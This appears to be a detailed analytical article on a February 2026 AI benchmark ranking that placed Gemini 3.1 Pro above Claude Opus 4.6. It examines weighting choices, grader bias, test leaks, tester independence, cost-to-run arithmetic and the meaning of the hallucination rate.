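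Other testers publish the uncertainty in their scores. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs benchmarks, tests most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and shows a range of one standard error on either side of the average. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) argues for attaching the range to the rank instead of the score, so a table might list a model as first to third. That would suit an index whose readers mainly want to know which model is ahead. But the paper analyzes only a single benchmark and leaves combining several for future work.

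### How far the weights would have to move

Changing the weights can reverse a ranking only if the models rank differently on different benchmarks. Reweighting hardly changed the ranking in *StoreBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that run a simulated online store. Its overall score gives 70% of the weight to business results, 20% to reliability and 10% to continuity. The researchers also tried weights of 50%, 40% and 10%, and business results alone. The top four models kept their order under all three schemes, and only models with similar scores in the middle of the ranking swapped places.

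Opus 4.6 was well ahead of Gemini on GDPval-AA, so some set of weights must put Opus first. Opus would have drawn level if the Agents category had counted for 49% of the index instead of 25%, with the other three categories sharing the rest equally. It would also have drawn level if the extra weight had gone to GDPval-AA alone, raising that benchmark to about 35%, roughly twice its actual share. For a buyer who would give office work more than about 35% of the weight, Opus came first on the company's own results.

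The table shows what other choices would have done to the February results. Where a benchmark drops out, the remaining weights grow in proportion.

| Weighting | Gemini's lead over Opus |
|---|---|
| Version 4.0, as used in February | 4.0 |
| Equal weight for all ten benchmarks | 5.6 |
| Without GDPval-AA | 7.7 |
| Without IFBench | 2.7 |
| Without IFBench, Terminal-Bench Hard and AA-Omniscience | 0.3 |
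| Weights of version 4.1 | 2.0 |

No single benchmark was decisive. Even without the three that helped Gemini most, the result is a tie, not a lead for Opus.

The last row uses the weights that Artificial Analysis (2026) adopted four months later, in June 2026. They shift weight toward agentic tasks, giving GDPval-AA 20% and the non-hallucination figure only 4%. The same update, version 4.1, also dropped IFBench and replaced three other benchmarks, so the calculation applies the new weights to February's results on the older tests. Gemini's lead falls by half, to two points, which is no larger than the pessimistic standard error. A modest change in the company's weights was therefore enough to make a fairly firm lead uncertain.

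Still, most other weightings favor Gemini. If every possible division of weight were equally likely, Gemini would have led under about 87% of divisions among the four categories and about 97% of divisions among the ten benchmarks. These percentages don't show which weights are sensible, and an average over all purposes doesn't help a company that buys a model for one purpose.

*BenchScope* (2026) ran a similar experiment on a much larger ranking, built from six benchmarks, and drew 10,000 random sets of weights. The choice of benchmarks affected the ranking more than the choice of weights did. Removing MMLU-Pro, whose results nearly duplicated those of another test, left the overall ranking almost unchanged (Kendall's tau of 0.946), and nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten. But the leader fell to fourth place, and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places. Gemini, by contrast,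 stays ahead of Opus whichever single benchmark is removed.

The conversion of GDPval-AA ratings into percentages also acts as a hidden weight. The scale appears to span 2,000 rating points, so Opus's 290-point lead became only 14.5 percentage points, even though a lead that size means Opus's work should win about 84% of comparisons with Gemini's. On a scale of about 750 points, Gemini and Opus would have tied with the published weights unchanged. A wide scale leaves room for both weak and strong models, but readers who look only at GDPval-AA's stated weight will overestimate how much a clear win in office work could add to a model's score.

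### Google's models as graders

Software graded just over half of version 4.0 by weight, and language models graded the rest. Google's models graded GDPval-AA and AA-Omniscience, which together made up 29% of the index. Anthropic, whose model finished second, supplied none of the graders.

GDPval-AA scores depend heavily on the grader's preferences. The grader is a model that compares two submissions for the same task, perhaps two slide decks, without the names of the models that made them, and picks the better one. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* identified the grader as Gemini 3 Pro when version 4.0 launched. According to Artificial Analysis's version history, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview later replaced it because the older model was being retired. From then on, the model at the top of the index was grading comparisons that could include its own work.

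Researchers have found that some language models rate their own answers too highly. *Play Favorites* (2025) found this bias in OpenAI's GPT models and in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but hardly any in weaker Claude models. The small open-weight model Llama 3 8B rated its own answers too low. *Play Favorites* also tested for favoritism toward other models from the same developer, which is closer to the situation in February, and found none in the Llama and Mistral families. It warns that even small effects can change a ranking when all the models score highly.

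*UDA* (2025) compared how different judges rated the same answers to Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests. The models rated their own answers anywhere from 38% lower to 90% higher than the other judges did, so a result for one judge is a poor guide to another.

Part of this apparent favoritism may be correct judgment, since a strong model's own answers may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tries to separate bias from correct judgment by comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with reference judgments of their quality, and counting only the excess as bias. More recent work, reviewed in *Who Judges Matters* (2026), has made similar corrections and still found judges that prefer models from their own family, even when they grade against a fixed list of criteria. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that Gemini 3 Pro favored its successor somewhat.

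Gemini 3.1 Pro finished behind four rival models on GDPval-AA even with a Google judge, which rated Opus 290 points higher. If the judge did favor Gemini, a neutral one would have placed it even further behind, and its overall lead would shrink. Under the index's formula, the lead would shrink by one index point for every 120 rating points of favoritism on GDPval-AA. To create the whole four-point lead, favoritism would have had to raise Gemini's rating by 480 points, from a true level of about 836. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B had a rating of 830 at low effort in the April table from Artificial Analysis, and it is hard to believe that Gemini 3.1 Pro was no better than that at office work.

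AA-Omniscience leaves the grader less freedom. The questions ask for short, exact facts, and the grader compares each response with a reference answer, using judgment mainly when an answer is close. If the reference is 24.8, a response of "25" should count as partially correct, which is neither a success nor a hallucination. Artificial Analysis originally chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader because it agreed with human graders more closely than GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b or a Qwen model did. That comparison covered only the original grader. While version 4.0 was in use, Google retired Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Artificial Analysis switched to Gemini 3 Flash.

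Gemini's advantage over Opus on AA-Omniscience was worth 1.1 index points. Even if that advantage came entirely from a biased grader, Gemini would still have led by 2.9 points. On the six benchmarks that software graded, with their weights scaled up to 100%, Gemini led by 8.1 points. Those benchmarks leave out the office work at which Opus was better, so 8.1 is no fairer a measure of the two models overall than the four-point lead. But it does rule out biased grading as the main source of Gemini's lead.

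Later changes to the index provide a partial check. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) moved Humanity's Last Exam, AA-LCR and AA-Omniscience to a single grader, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which it chose for its strong agreement with human judgment. Most models' index scores changed by less than a point, with the largest change a 2.7-point rise for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, and the same models stayed at the top. The update also revised a customer-service benchmark, so the change of grader may not explain all of these differences. Replacing a Google grader with a competitor's had reassuringly little effect, although OpenAI also has models in the ranking.

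For GDPval-AA, which compares office work, Artificial Analysis has instead used a panel of three judges since June 2026, with one chosen for each comparison. Its newer office benchmark, AA-Briefcase, uses the same arrangement with judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The company says the panel there reduces bias toward submissions from the judge's own model or model family. So it considered the problem serious enough to fix, but the fix came after the February ranking.

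### Leaked questions and wrong answer keys

Models can learn answers from public test questions. Artificial Analysis's methodology page links to public copies of the tasks for eight of the ten benchmarks in version 4.0. Those eight benchmarks made up 81% of the index by weight. The exceptions are CritPt, whose problems the company describes as unpublished, and AA-Omniscience, which had 600 of its 6,000 questions in a public sample. GDPval-AA accounts for 17 of the 81 percentage points and has no fixed answers to memorize, though a developer could still train a model on its 220 tasks. The remaining 65% had public tasks and answers that software or a grader could check.

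A leak would have affected the ranking only if it helped Gemini more than Opus. Comparing Gemini's lead on public and unpublished questions is one way to check. Gemini led Opus by 7.8 points on the seven public benchmarks with checkable answers, averaged with their index weights, and by 7.3 points on AA-Omniscience and CritPt, whose questions are unpublished. If memorized answers had produced much of the lead, it should have been clearly smaller on the unpublished questions, but it was almost the same.

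Two benchmarks are a small sample, and they test facts and physics, while several of the public ones test programming. A modest leak in one benchmark could go unnoticed. Unpublished questions are not perfectly secret either, because a developer receives them, without the answers, through its API whenever a tester runs one of its models. Artificial Analysis removed the 600 public questions from AA-Omniscience when it revised the benchmark for version 5.0 of the index in October 2026, which suggests that it considers exposure a real risk.

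Errors in the tests are easier to document. Four of February's ten benchmarks had errors that were later corrected, including the 16 faulty answers in AA-LCR. The Humanity's Last Exam team cleaned and refined its questions with researchers' help and released 1,000 of them as HLE-Diamond, which replaced the original in the index in October. A revision of CritPt's 70 problems corrected errors, typos and statements that left out necessary information. The new version of AA-Omniscience fixes questions that were ambiguous or wrong.

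Errors in an answer key tend to hide differences between models. If a tenth of the answers in Humanity's Last Exam were wrong and neither model matched them, Gemini's measured lead of eight percentage points would be a lead of 8.9 points on the remaining questions. Errors would favor Gemini only if it matched the key's wrong answers more often than Opus did, whether by coincidence or because it had memorized the key. But even if Gemini's whole advantage on the exam came from such errors, correcting them would reduce its lead on the index by only one point.

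### How independent the tester was

Artificial Analysis disclosed in its announcement that Google DeepMind had given it access to Gemini 3.1 Pro before the release. Early access lets Artificial Analysis publish a full set of results on the day a model comes out, but it also gives developers some power over the company, since they can withhold the next model if they dislike the results. The developer also supplies the version under test. These are reasons to look for tests by people who used the public version, though they are not evidence that Google influenced the score.

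Some of the developers in the ranking are probably also customers of Artificial Analysis, which used the highlights of its report on the third quarter of 2025 to invite readers to join "the world's leading AI labs and enterprises" as subscribers (Artificial Analysis, 2025). In November 2026 the company also announced a partnership with Google DeepMind to launch a benchmark, created by Google's researchers, that tests office work with complex visual files. The announcement came nine months after the Gemini ranking, so it doesn't show what the relationship was in February, but a tester that launches a developer's benchmark while ranking its models has an obvious conflict of interest to manage.

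Andrew Ng, who founded DeepLearning.AI, has a reason to want the index to be influential because of his investment, but no obvious reason to want Google in first place. The investment is mainly relevant when DeepLearning.AI praises the index.

The company sells to several rivals, which probably limits favoritism toward any one of them, since a visible bias would drive away the others. The February announcement's headline calls Google the leader in AI, but the text also reports that Gemini trailed four models in office work and cost nearly twice as much to test as GLM-5.

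Outsiders can check much of the ranking. Artificial Analysis publishes its prompts and scoring rules, and the seven public benchmarks with checkable answers supplied five points of Gemini's advantage over Opus. The rest is harder to reproduce because the judge that produced the February GDPval-AA ratings is no longer in service, most of the AA-Omniscience questions were never published, and researchers need approval to use the server that grades CritPt. Readers therefore have to trust the company most on the benchmarks that are best protected against leaks.

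## What "less than half the cost" means

The cost claim is easier to check than the score, because it depends only on token counts and published prices:

cost to run = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

Artificial Analysis reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $892 to run. Two weeks earlier, it had reported $2,486 for Claude Opus 4.6 at max effort and $2,304 for GPT-5.2 at xhigh. Gemini cost 36% as much as Opus and 39% as much as GPT-5.2, so "less than half" understated the difference.

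The announcement was less precise about GLM-5, the open-weight model in fifth place, which cost $547. It says Gemini cost about twice as much, but the ratio is 1.6. Both "about twice" and "less than half the cost" understate how cheap Gemini was, so neither suggests favoritism toward Google. The Decoder's headline said Gemini cost less than half as much as "its rivals", which is true of Opus and GPT-5.2 but not of GLM-5.

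Google's prices looked high in November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro had the same rates. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3 Pro* (2025) called them premium pricing and listed the model among the most expensive to run. By February, Google's closest competitors either charged about twice as much per token or used more than twice as many output tokens.

### Lower prices or fewer tokens

Artificial Analysis published each model's total cost and number of output tokens, but not its number of input tokens. A reader can work out the input count by subtracting the cost of the output from the total and dividing the remainder by the input price. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of what models cost in use, is the source for the GPT-5.2 prices.

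| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | GPT-5.2 (xhigh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to run | $892 | $2,486 | $2,304 |
| Output tokens | 57 million | 58 million | 130 million |
| Output price per million | $12 | $25 | $14 |
| Cost of output | $684 | $1,450 | $1,820 |
| Remainder, for input | $208 | $1,036 | $484 |
| Input price per million | $2 | $5 | $1.75 |
| Implied input tokens | 104 million | 207 million | 277 million |

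The last row is approximate because the company rounded its output counts to the nearest million, which makes Gemini's implied input uncertain by about three million tokens. The calculation also assumes that no request reached 200,000 input tokens, where Google's higher rates start. That seems reasonable, since even the long-document questions in AA-LCR have only about 100,000.

Gemini and Opus generated almost the same amount of output, so Gemini's saving came mainly from price. At Google's rates, Opus's tokens would have cost about $1,110 instead of $2,486. By this calculation, price accounts for $1,376 of the $1,594 difference, or 86%, and Opus's heavier use of input accounts for the rest. If we instead price Gemini's tokens at Anthropic's rates, price accounts for 66%. The results differ because part of the saving comes from lower prices and lower token use combined, which the first calculation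 attributes to price and the second to token use.

Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than GPT-5.2 mainly because it used fewer tokens. OpenAI's rates were close to Google's, and its input rate was slightly lower. GPT-5.2's tokens would have cost about $2,110 at Google's rates, so lower token use explains at least 86% of the difference in cost.

This matters for a buyer with different work. Google charged 40% of Anthropic's rate for input and 48% for output, so if Gemini and Opus use the same number of tokens on a job, Gemini costs less than half as much, whatever the mix of input and output. But GPT-5.2 costs nearly the same as Gemini on a job where it uses as few tokens.

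Opus read twice as much input as Gemini on the same tests. The amount can differ because, in an agentic task, the software resends the whole history of the task at each step, including every earlier command and result. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the history, a model that finishes in ten steps reads 1,000 tokens, then 2,000, and so on up to 10,000, for a total of 55,000. A model that takes 20 steps reads 210,000. Opus may have taken more steps on its agentic tasks, which would fit its better result on the office work in GDPval-AA.

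Different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, may also play a part. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* distinguishes native tokens, which a model's own tokenizer produces and its developer usually bills for, from a standard unit the company uses to compare speeds. A million native Gemini tokens may not hold the same amount of text as a million native Opus tokens. This doesn't distort the bill, because customers pay for native tokens.

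### What cached input would have changed

In the ten-step example, only 10,000 of the 55,000 input tokens are new. The model has already read the other 45,000, so they can be billed as cached input, which costs a tenth of the normal rate on Google's price list. That would cut the input cost by 74%.

The February figures left out these discounts. Artificial Analysis acknowledged this when it reported Opus's cost and said it would include them soon. According to its version history, it did so in June. The omission made every model look more expensive than it would be for a customer who used the discounts, and it affected Opus most, because input made up 42% of Opus's bill and only 23% of Gemini's.

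Even if input had been free for both models, Gemini would have cost less than half as much as Opus: $684 against $1,450 for output, or 47%. Anthropic, like Google, charges a tenth of its normal input rate for cached input. As long as the two models have the same share of their input cached, Gemini's cost stays between 36% and 45% of Opus's.

The claim could be false if the models had different shares of their input cached. The table discounts the cached share of each model's input by 90% and excludes storage and other fees.

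| Gemini's input cached | Opus's input cached | Gemini's cost | Opus's cost | Gemini's cost as a share of Opus's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | $892 | $2,486 | 36% |
| 80% | 80% | $742 | $1,740 | 43% |
| 100% | 100% | $705 | $1,554 | 45% |
| 50% | 90% | $798 | $1,647 | 48% |
| 0% | 75% | $892 | $1,787 | 50% |
| 0% | 100% | $892 | $1,554 | 57% |

If none of Gemini's input had been cached, "less than half" would have been false once more than 75% of Opus's input was cached. If half of Gemini's input had been cached, that threshold would have been 95%. If Gemini's cached share had been 62% or more, the claim would have held however much of Opus's input was cached. Even in the last row, the most unfavorable case, Gemini is still much cheaper than Opus.

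The table leaves out caching fees that would raise the costs of both models. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic charges 25% more than the normal input rate to cache text for five minutes. If that surcharge had applied to all of Opus's new input, its cached share would have had to exceed 81% instead of 75%. Google charges $4.50 per million tokens per hour to store cached text, and each rereading saves $1.80 per million, so caching saves money only if the model rereads the text at least three times an hour. It would easily save money for an agent that rereads its history at every step, but not for a person who asks two questions about a long contract.

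For GPT-5.2, the claim holds with or without caching. Its output alone cost $1,820, and half of that, $910, is slightly more than Gemini's whole bill without any discount.

The discount for cached input varies more among other developers. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which compares the control programs that run AI agents, lists official prices for eight models. DeepSeek charges about 3% of its normal rate for cached input on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while Z.ai charges 19% on GLM-5.3. A cost ranking that leaves out caching is therefore least reliable for agentic work, which rereads the most text, and for comparisons between developers with very different discounts.

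Caching matters less when a model reasons at length. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026), which compares language models with cheaper models built for searching and sorting text, gives a full cost breakdown for Gemini 3 Flash. Caching covered 69% of the model's input and saved about $12. But the model also generated 14.3 million reasoning tokens, and output accounted for $48 of the $56 bill.

### Gemini 3 Pro's two prices

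According to the February announcement, Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $892 to run, which is $72 (9%) more than the $820 it gives for Gemini 3 Pro. But in January, The Decoder reported $988 for Gemini 3 Pro on the same version of the index, which would make Gemini 3.1 Pro 10% cheaper.

Artificial Analysis has not explained the $168 difference. Its version history lists two changes during version 4.0 that could have affected costs. The company dropped a few Terminal-Bench Hard tasks that depended on outside software, and it revised GDPval-AA to better handle rare failures of the environment where models run code. The history gives no exact date for either change.

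Fewer tasks would have lowered the cost of every model, but GPT-5.2's cost fell by less than 1% over the same period, from $2,322 to $2,304. A 17% fall for Gemini 3 Pro alone looks more like a new test run or a corrected token count than a change in the index. Whatever the cause, a model's cost to run can shift by a sixth without any change in its list price. An error of that size could change the result of the comparison between the two Gemini models, but not the comparison with Opus.

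In the February figures, Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $72 more to run than its predecessor. It used about a million more output tokens, which accounts for $12 of the difference. The other $60 would pay for 30 million more input tokens, so the new model probably took more steps in its agentic tasks. The announcement's figure of 2% more tokens counts only output, so it excludes any increase in input tokens.

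### Effort settings are also a choice of price

At max effort, the setting in the February comparison, Opus 4.6 used twice as many output tokens as Opus 4.5, which used 29 million. If Opus 4.6 had also used 29 million, with the same input, it would have cost $1,761, and Gemini's $892 would have been slightly more than half of that. A customer who runs Opus at a lower effort setting can therefore expect to save less with Gemini than the announcement suggests, though Opus's score would probably be lower too.

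The range can be wide in later models. On the second version of GDPval-AA, Claude Opus 5 used about eight times as many output tokens at max effort as at low. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in October that Claude Opus 5.5 cost $0.98 per task at low effort and $10.04 at max, and that its score rose from 35 to 58. The top setting is not always the best value. At high and xhigh, the two settings below max, Opus 5 could outperform both Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 at a lower cost per task.

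A higher reasoning effort setting does not always improve results or cost more. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) measured the cost of using models as graders. High effort made GPT-5.4 the most expensive option, at $6.12 per 1,000 calls, without a matching gain in accuracy. One model in the study cost more at medium effort than at high, $2.81 against $1.91, because it reasoned longer at medium.

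If a request doesn't specify an effort level, the model uses the developer's default. Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models default to medium effort, while Anthropic documents high as the default for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5. A customer who compares two developers' models without setting the effort level may be comparing them at different levels.

Moon also tested whether explicitly requesting the default effort setting matters. Sonnet 5 attempted 30 problems from the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, each five times with high effort requested and five times with the setting left out. According to Anthropic's documentation, the two should be equivalent. Yet calls cost an average of 8.0 cents with high effort requested and 7.0 cents without. The 95% range for the difference is 0.2 to 2.0 cents, so chance alone is an unlikely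 explanation, although the high-effort call always went first in each pair. Accuracy was 92.7% with the request and 91.3% without, too close to tell apart.

Moon divided the total cost by the number of correct answers, so money spent on wrong answers raises the result. Sonnet 5 cost 8.7 cents per correct answer with high effort requested and 7.7 cents without. GPT-5.6 Terra solved 28 of the 30 problems at 2.5 cents per correct answer, or about $0.70 in total. Claude Fable 5 solved all 30 at 21.6 cents each, or $6.47 in total. Whether the two extra correct answers are worth the difference depends on how serious a wrong answer would be for the user, which neither cost to run nor cost per correct answer measures.

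### From cost to run to cost per task

In June 2026 Artificial Analysis began to report the average cost per index task and to count cached input at its discounted price. Artificial Analysis (2026) described cost per task as the total cost divided by the number of tasks. But according to its current methodology, the company calculates the average cost of a task within each benchmark, then averages those figures using the benchmarks' weights in the index.

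The difference is large when an index combines a few long tasks with thousands of short questions. For example, an index might have two equally weighted benchmarks, one with 1,000 questions that cost 1 cent each and one with 100 office tasks that cost $2 each. The total is $210. Dividing that by 1,100 tasks gives 19 cents, because most of the tasks are short questions. The weighted average is about $1 per task.

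The company was probably using the weighted method from the start, despite its description. In June it listed Claude Opus 4.8 at $1.78 per task. If that were a plain average, the total bill would have been at least $14,500, because AA-Omniscience and Humanity's Last Exam alone had more than 8,000 questions. Opus 4.6 had cost $2,486 in total in February, at the same token prices and without any discount for caching. The index became more demanding in June, but hardly enough to explain a sixfold increase.

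Artificial Analysis revised the method again on 30 July. A notice on its home page says only that the change slightly raised the estimates and barely affected how models compare. By August the site also excluded the repeated attempts that many benchmarks require when calculating cost to run, so a new figure may not be comparable with the $892 from February.

The company now estimates cached input for the cost calculation by combining the token counts each provider reports with regular measurements of how often the provider's cache works for that model. This is more representative than the cache's performance on the day of the test, which an unusually busy or quiet service could have skewed. It also means a model's cost per task could change without a new test.

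The table lists selected published figures. The July values come from Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) and the company's article on Opus 5.

| Date | Index version | Model and effort setting | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 June 2026 | 4.1 | Claude Fable 5 | $3.25 |
| | | Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | $1.78 |
| | | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | $0.99 |
| | | DeepSeek V4 Pro (max) | $0.04 |
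| 17 July 2026 | 4.1 | Claude Fable 5 (max) | $2.75 |
| | | Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | $1.80 |
| | | GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | $1.04 |
| 24 July 2026 | 4.1 | Claude Opus 5 (max) | $2.03 |
| 27 October 2026 | 5.0 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | $13.04 |
| | | Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | $10.04 |
| | | GPT-6 Astra (max) | $6.24 |
| | | GPT-6.1 Sol (max) | $1.27 |
| | | GPT-6.1 Terra (max) | $0.96 |

Version 5.0 of the index has different and harder tasks, so its costs are comparable only with each other. They don't show that Anthropic's Opus models became five times as expensive between July and October. In the October results, Opus 5.5 cost almost eight times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol and scored only a few points higher. The spread in cost among leading models is wider than in February, when Opus 4.6 cost 4.5 times as much as GLM-5.

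A cost figure needs a date even when the index stays the same. Claude Fable 5's cost per task fell by 15% between mid-June and mid-July, while the figures for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 hardly changed. The programmer Simon Willison noted that Google had scheduled the input, cached input and output prices of Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon to double on 1 December 2026. A cost per task calculated for either model in November is therefore half what it would be for the same tasks at December's prices.

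The $1.74 on Gemini 3.1 Pro's Artificial Analysis page is a blended price per million tokens, though it is easy to mistake for a cost per task. Artificial Analysis assumes that out of every ten tokens, seven are cached input, two are new input and one is output: (7 × $0.20 + 2 × $2 + 1 × $12) / 10 = $1.74. The same formula gives $3.85 for Opus 4.6. A blended price doesn't measure how many tokens a model needs, and it depends heavily on the assumed mix. In the February test, more than a third of Gemini's tokens were output and Artificial Analysis counted no cached input, so the average price was $5.54 per million.

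### The same workload at list price and in practice

Chen and colleagues provide the best test of whether the February comparison holds for other work. They gave eight models nearly 12,000 questions from nine public collections and calculated the cost with Artificial Analysis's formula, using the same token prices as the index and no caching discount. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $1,169 and Opus 4.6 cost $768, so Gemini cost 152% as much as Opus, compared with 36% on the index. GPT-5.2 cost less than both, at $527.

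| Questions | Number | Gemini 3.1 Pro, per question | Opus 4.6, per question | Gemini's cost as a share of Opus's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended requests (ArenaHard) | 750 | 4.9¢ | 9.7¢ | 51% |
| Visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 400 | 17.6¢ | 21.3¢ | 83% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 198 | 7.8¢ | 9.3¢ | 84% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 60 | 14.2¢ | 15.8¢ | 90% |
| Mathematics (LiveMathBench) | 120 | 6.8¢ | 7.5¢ | 90% |
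| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 2,056 | 21.7¢ | 18.5¢ | 117% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 962 | 11.1¢ | 8.0¢ | 138% |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 3,000 | 3.7¢ | 2.5¢ | 149% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 4,326 | 8.5¢ | 1.0¢ | 889% |
| All questions | 11,872 | 9.8¢ | 6.5¢ | 152% |

Gemini was cheaper than Opus in five of the nine collections, but it never cost less than half as much. It generated 91.9 million reasoning tokens, nearly four times Opus's 24.2 million, which more than canceled out Google's lower prices. SimpleQA had the largest effect on the total, but even without it Gemini would have cost 10% more than Opus.

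The settings explain part of the contrast with the index. Chen and colleagues ran Opus with its older extended thinking mode, not at the max effort that Artificial Analysis chose, so Opus probably reasoned less than it did in the index. They also asked only single questions, while the index includes long agentic tasks in which Opus reads a lot of input at Anthropic's higher price. The two results don't contradict each other, but the February ratio does not apply to a user who asks single questions and leaves Opus at a moderate setting.

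Such reversals, in which the model with the lower list price cost more, occurred in 22% of the 252 comparisons between two models on the same collection. According to Moon, the proportion in a later version of the study was about one in three of 336 comparisons. When Chen and colleagues recalculated the costs without reasoning tokens, 70% of the reversals disappeared.

A company that pays about $95 a month for Opus to answer 10,000 short factual questions would expect, from list prices, to pay between $38 and $46 for Gemini. At the rate measured on SimpleQA, it would pay about $850. For 10,000 open-ended requests like those in ArenaHard, it would pay about $970 for Opus and about $490 for Gemini, which is close to what the list prices suggest.

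A buyer can find out which case applies by running a sample of real requests through both models and comparing the bills. The sample has to be large enough to average out the wide differences in cost between requests. Chen and colleagues tried to predict the cost of a question from the costs of similar ones, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro the predictions explained less than 1% of the variation. The cost can also vary between runs of the same question. Over six runs of one mathematics problem, GPT-5.2 used up to 2.9 times as many reasoning tokens in its longest run as in its shortest, and GPT-5 Mini used up to 9.7 times as many.

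## What the fall in the hallucination rate measures

Gemini 3.1 Pro had a hallucination rate of 50% on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, but got only 23 or 24 of every 100 questions wrong. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% and got about 40 wrong. Both models answered just over half of the questions correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro made fewer mistakes mainly because it declined to answer more often.

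### How the questions are written and graded

AA-Omniscience has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. According to Artificial Analysis's paper on the benchmark, an automated agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from official documentation and other recognized sources, then revised or removed unclear ones. A question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law could have several answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It also dropped a question about the date of the last change to the Python 3.13 documentation, because knowing that date has little to do with knowing Python.

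The company wanted questions only an expert in the field could answer, so it also tried them on models from many laboratories to make sure they were hard enough. Gemini's share of wrong answers on this test is therefore a poor measure of how often it is wrong about everyday facts.

Models answer from memory, without web search or other tools. They are told to give only the answer, and that admitting they don't know is better than giving a wrong answer. Few people tell a chatbot this, so a model may guess more often in ordinary use than on the test.

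A grader model then compares each response with a reference answer and assigns one of four grades. The examples are from the grader's instructions.

| Grade | Reference answer | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | NAS | NAS, with the acronym spelled out |
| Partly correct | A profit of $28 million | $28.1 million |
| Incorrect | Faulkner County | Polk County |
| Not attempted | Carl Ginet | Not aware, but perhaps Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet |

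The last example shows that a model can avoid the penalty for a wrong guess by first saying that it does not know. It also gets no credit if the guess is right, so hedging every answer would reduce its accuracy to zero. The grading is otherwise strict enough to mark "1.5" incorrect when the reference answer for a software version is "1.5.0", so some errors counted as hallucinations are incomplete answers rather than inventions.

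### Three measures from the same four counts

Let *c* be the number of correct answers, *p* the partly correct ones, *i* the incorrect ones and *a* the questions the model did not attempt. Artificial Analysis reports three measures:

- Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The denominator for accuracy and the Omniscience Index is all the questions, but for the hallucination rate it is only those the model did not answer correctly. From the accuracy and the hallucination rate, a reader can estimate how many answers were right, wrong and missing. The next table does this for the two Gemini models, using figures from Artificial Analysis' February announcement and, for Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy, the 54% that VentureBeat reported in January.

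| Per 100 questions | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 54 | 53 |
| Wrong | 40.5 | 23.5 |
| Unanswered | 5.5 | 23.5 |
| Hallucination rate | 40.5 / 46 = 88% | 23.5 / 47 = 50% |
| Omniscience Index | 54 − 40.5 = 13.5 | 53 − 23.5 = 29.5 |

The published Omniscience Index scores were 13 for Gemini 3 Pro and 30 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both match the table to within a point. The table counts partly correct answers as unanswered, which makes little difference because they are rare. Figures that Artificial Analysis (2026) published for a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, imply only two or three partly correct answers per 100 questions.

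*Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* wrongly defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. Under that definition, Gemini 3 Pro's 54% accuracy and 88% hallucination rate would add up to an impossible 142%. A later article from the same publisher, *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*, defines the rate correctly. If unanswered questions are left out, the share of answers that are wrong is 31% (23.5 / 76.5) for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 43% for Gemini 3 Pro.

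### Whether the new model declined the right questions

Gemini 3.1 Pro got far fewer questions wrong than Gemini 3 Pro and almost as many right. If it had cut its wrong answers by declining questions at random, it would have lost many correct answers too. Artificial Analysis' results page from early March lists both models' accuracy and hallucination rates with enough decimal places to recover the counts. Out of 6,000 questions, Gemini 3 Pro had 3,354 right, 2,406 wrong and 240 unanswered or partly right. Gemini 3.1 Pro had 3,315 right, 1,339 wrong and 1,346 unanswered or partly right.

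The new model therefore gave 1,067 fewer wrong answers and only 39 fewer right ones. If Gemini 3 Pro had withheld 1,106 of its answers at random, about 640 would have been correct. These are net changes, so Gemini 3.1 Pro may have declined more than 39 questions that its predecessor got right and made up for them by correctly answering others that its predecessor had not. Even so, the result is good evidence that Gemini 3.1 Pro was much better than chance at declining questions it would have answered wrongly.

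In the March figures, Gemini 3 Pro's hallucination rate was 91% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was still 50%, so the fall was 41 percentage points instead of February's 38. Both models' accuracy was about two points higher. Artificial Analysis gave no reason for the changes, but its change of grader may have affected borderline answers. The gap between the two models on the Omniscience Index was 17 points in both months.

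With Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google reduced the guessing while keeping the model's knowledge, whereas the previous generation had gained accuracy without hallucinating less. On the March page, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 87%. Gemini 3 Pro raised accuracy by 17 points, but its hallucination rate was slightly higher. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributed that model's first place in November 2025 mainly to its accuracy.

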